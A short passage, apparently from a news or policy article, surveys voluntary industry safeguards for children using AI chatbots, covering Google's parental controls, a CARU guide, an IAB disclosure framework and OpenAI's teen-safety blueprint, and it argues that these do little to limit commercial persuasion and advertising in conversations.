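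Companies have adopted some safeguards voluntarily. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only through an account that a parent controls, and says it prevents the chatbot from acting as a companion to minors. Industry codes have been less useful on persuasion. CARU, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, has published a risk guide on generative AI and children, but Kopp finds that it doesn't deal with systems that optimise for commercial results. A disclosure framework from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, applies only when AI "materially" affects authenticity, a threshold that the industry itself sets. OpenAI has offered legislators its blueprint for teenage safety as a model, but the blueprint contains nothing binding on advertising in conversations.
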